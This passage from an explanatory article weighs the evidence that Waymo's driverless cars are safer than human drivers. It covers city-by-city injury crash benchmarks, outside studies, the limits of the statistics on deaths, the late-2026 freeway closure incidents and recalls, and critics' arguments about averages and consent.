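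The Safety Board can also limit a release by excluding dense fog, installing the new version on only part of the fleet, capping the total mileage or allowing more miles in some cities than in others. For example, if engineers cannot rule out a rate as high as one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 50,000 miles keeps the chance of such a crash to at most about 5%. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it also exposes the public to a version that is still being tested.

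### 82% fewer than whom?

Waymo's best public evidence of safety is its record on the road. It compares how often its driverless cars and human-driven cars in the same areas are in crashes that injure somebody, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
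| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, about 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected at the human rate. With this many crashes, the choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. The human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three between cities, while Waymo's rate varies fairly little. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the expected crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 73%.

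Waymo adjusts its San Francisco benchmark for location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it gives more weight to the human crash rate in the places where its cars drive most. This is fairer than using a citywide average, but Waymo cannot adjust for everything. Human crash rates are higher late at night, for example, and Waymo has no suitable mileage data by time of day to account for this.

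Waymo also corrects for crashes that people never report to the police, which federal researchers estimate make up 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human benchmark falls to about 2.6 and the reduction to 74%. If San Francisco is also left out, the reduction is still about 60%, so the conclusion does not depend on either choice.

Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the benchmark for human drivers must also count vehicles. Counting crashes instead is a common mistake that would make Waymo's cars look worse than they are. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so this would cut the human benchmark by almost half.

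Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for measuring the effect on today's roads, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo might want a comparison with attentive drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for them because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re gives a partial answer. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

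The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

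The IIHS result for injuries is very close to Waymo's, but the city results differ. San Francisco had the smallest reduction of the three largest markets in IIHS's figures for all police-reportable crashes, at 35%, but it has the largest reduction in Waymo's table of injury crashes. The two measures cover different sets of crashes and need not agree, but the contrast is another reason not to rely on one city's figure.

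### Too few miles to count deaths

The comparison is weaker for the worst outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death, or about three crashes against an expected 58. If it cannot obtain the police report for a possible serious crash in time, it marks the case "unknown". Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to about 90%, which would still be large.

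Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 271 million miles without a single death would show only that the true rate is below about 1.1, which is barely better than the human average. To show a rate 80% below the human one, Waymo would need roughly 1.2 billion miles without a death. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need more than four more years. The software would also change many times before then. (The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so a proper comparison would need a local benchmark.)

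Waymo currently uses simulation to argue that its cars are safe. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging because speeding and drunk driving cause many deaths, and the software does neither. But researchers cannot use crashes between human drivers to discover the new kinds of mistakes that a driverless car may make.

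The journalist David Zipper wrote in Bloomberg that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. *We Absolutely Do Know That Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) replies that the risk of a serious crash is 80% to 90% lower in a Waymo. The reply is convincing about injuries on city streets, but nobody yet knows whether Waymos also reduce the risk of death.

### The closed lanes of November

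Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its worst recent trouble has occurred. In early November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only in California. Its cars continued to carry passengers on other streets.

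Two recalls followed, apparently covering the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the recall over closed freeway lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has no permanent remedy yet, so it keeps the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions but crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem by 6 November.

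None of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they do not affect the 82% figure. Even if a rare situation did lead to injuries, the average would hardly change. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million miles and human drivers injure someone in one case out of 100. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about three injury crashes in this situation. If Waymo's cars were ten times worse, they would have about 27, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. That is true of common situations, but the crash rate is little evidence of how the cars handle any particular rare one.

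The construction closures were also a known problem. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled the software and began installing a fix on 16 June, but the problem returned in the autumn.

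Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after 13 entries in spring and 11 more in autumn. The incidents also came in clusters, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. Five or seven cars in a fleet can drive past the same kind of sign in a day, whereas a human driver who misreads a sign usually affects only one car.

In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a stopped school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to software released that August. Waymo caught the event through its monitoring and issued a new version in November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the new version was released.

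Finding a rare failure may therefore be easier than showing that a fix works. By the rule of three, showing that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo can simulate many of these encounters, but the results are useful evidence only if the simulated cones, signs and lorries resemble real ones. The DMV now wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. This requirement is close to the prior approval that Waymo did not need from a federal regulator, but it applies only to freeways and came only after the failures.

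While Waymo works on a remedy for a problem, it usually shrinks the operational design domain. NHTSA (2026) reports that after an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road in April 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as interim measures. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to prompt such restrictions before a failure.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo makes its crash statistics unusually easy to check. A federal order requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, a list of the crash reports it counted and the figures it uses to adjust for location. Anyone can download these and repeat the calculation with another benchmark. Three papers on the method have appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and an earlier insurance study with Swiss Re also passed peer review. Reviewers do not check each update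 to Waymo's website.

Waymo gives up relatively little by releasing its crash and mileage data. The company has to report the crashes anyway, and mileage helps competitors much less than the road data that companies use for training and keep private. Outsiders still cannot see the evidence in the safety case, most of the release targets or the full simulation results. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), a study of how to approve experimental vehicles, also notes that release documents and the specific requirements for removing safety drivers are not public.

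Other developers disclose less about their record. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving General Motors' Cruise from 2021 to 2024 and 89 involving Waymo. These counts don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile, and IIHS could not calculate a rate because only Waymo provided its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. This method can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not whether the fleet crashes often.

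Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, is more open than Waymo about its safety argument. It has published the structure and topics of its safety case, so outsiders can look for missing claims. Waymo's data lets outsiders check its results but not the full argument that led the company to expect them, and a regulator would want both.

Even published numbers can lead to opposite conclusions. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. By Waymo's figures, its cars go about 90 million miles between crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. American drivers as a whole go roughly 70 to 90 million miles between deaths, not counting serious injuries. New York's for-hire cars are unlikely to do much better than that, so the two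 sides probably count serious crashes differently.

### Is a better average enough?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the first draft of UL 4600, has long argued that a lower average crash rate does not make a driverless car acceptably safe. He says a company must also show that its cars do not drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto particular people. Waymo can partly answer the concern about shifting risk, since it reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, but it has no such figure for road workers.

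In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues agree that a company needs to look at both average results and single events. But nearly all of Waymo's published results are averages, and the public mostly learns about single events from recalls, regulators and passengers' videos.

A more basic objection is that companies are experimenting on people without their consent. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who says that a drug company cannot skip the rules for a cancer trial by pointing out that patients would die of cancer anyway. Waymo replies by citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is strong once the cars have been shown to be safer. Waymo now has good evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries on city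 streets, but it had to collect much of that evidence by driving on public roads before anyone could know whether they were safer.
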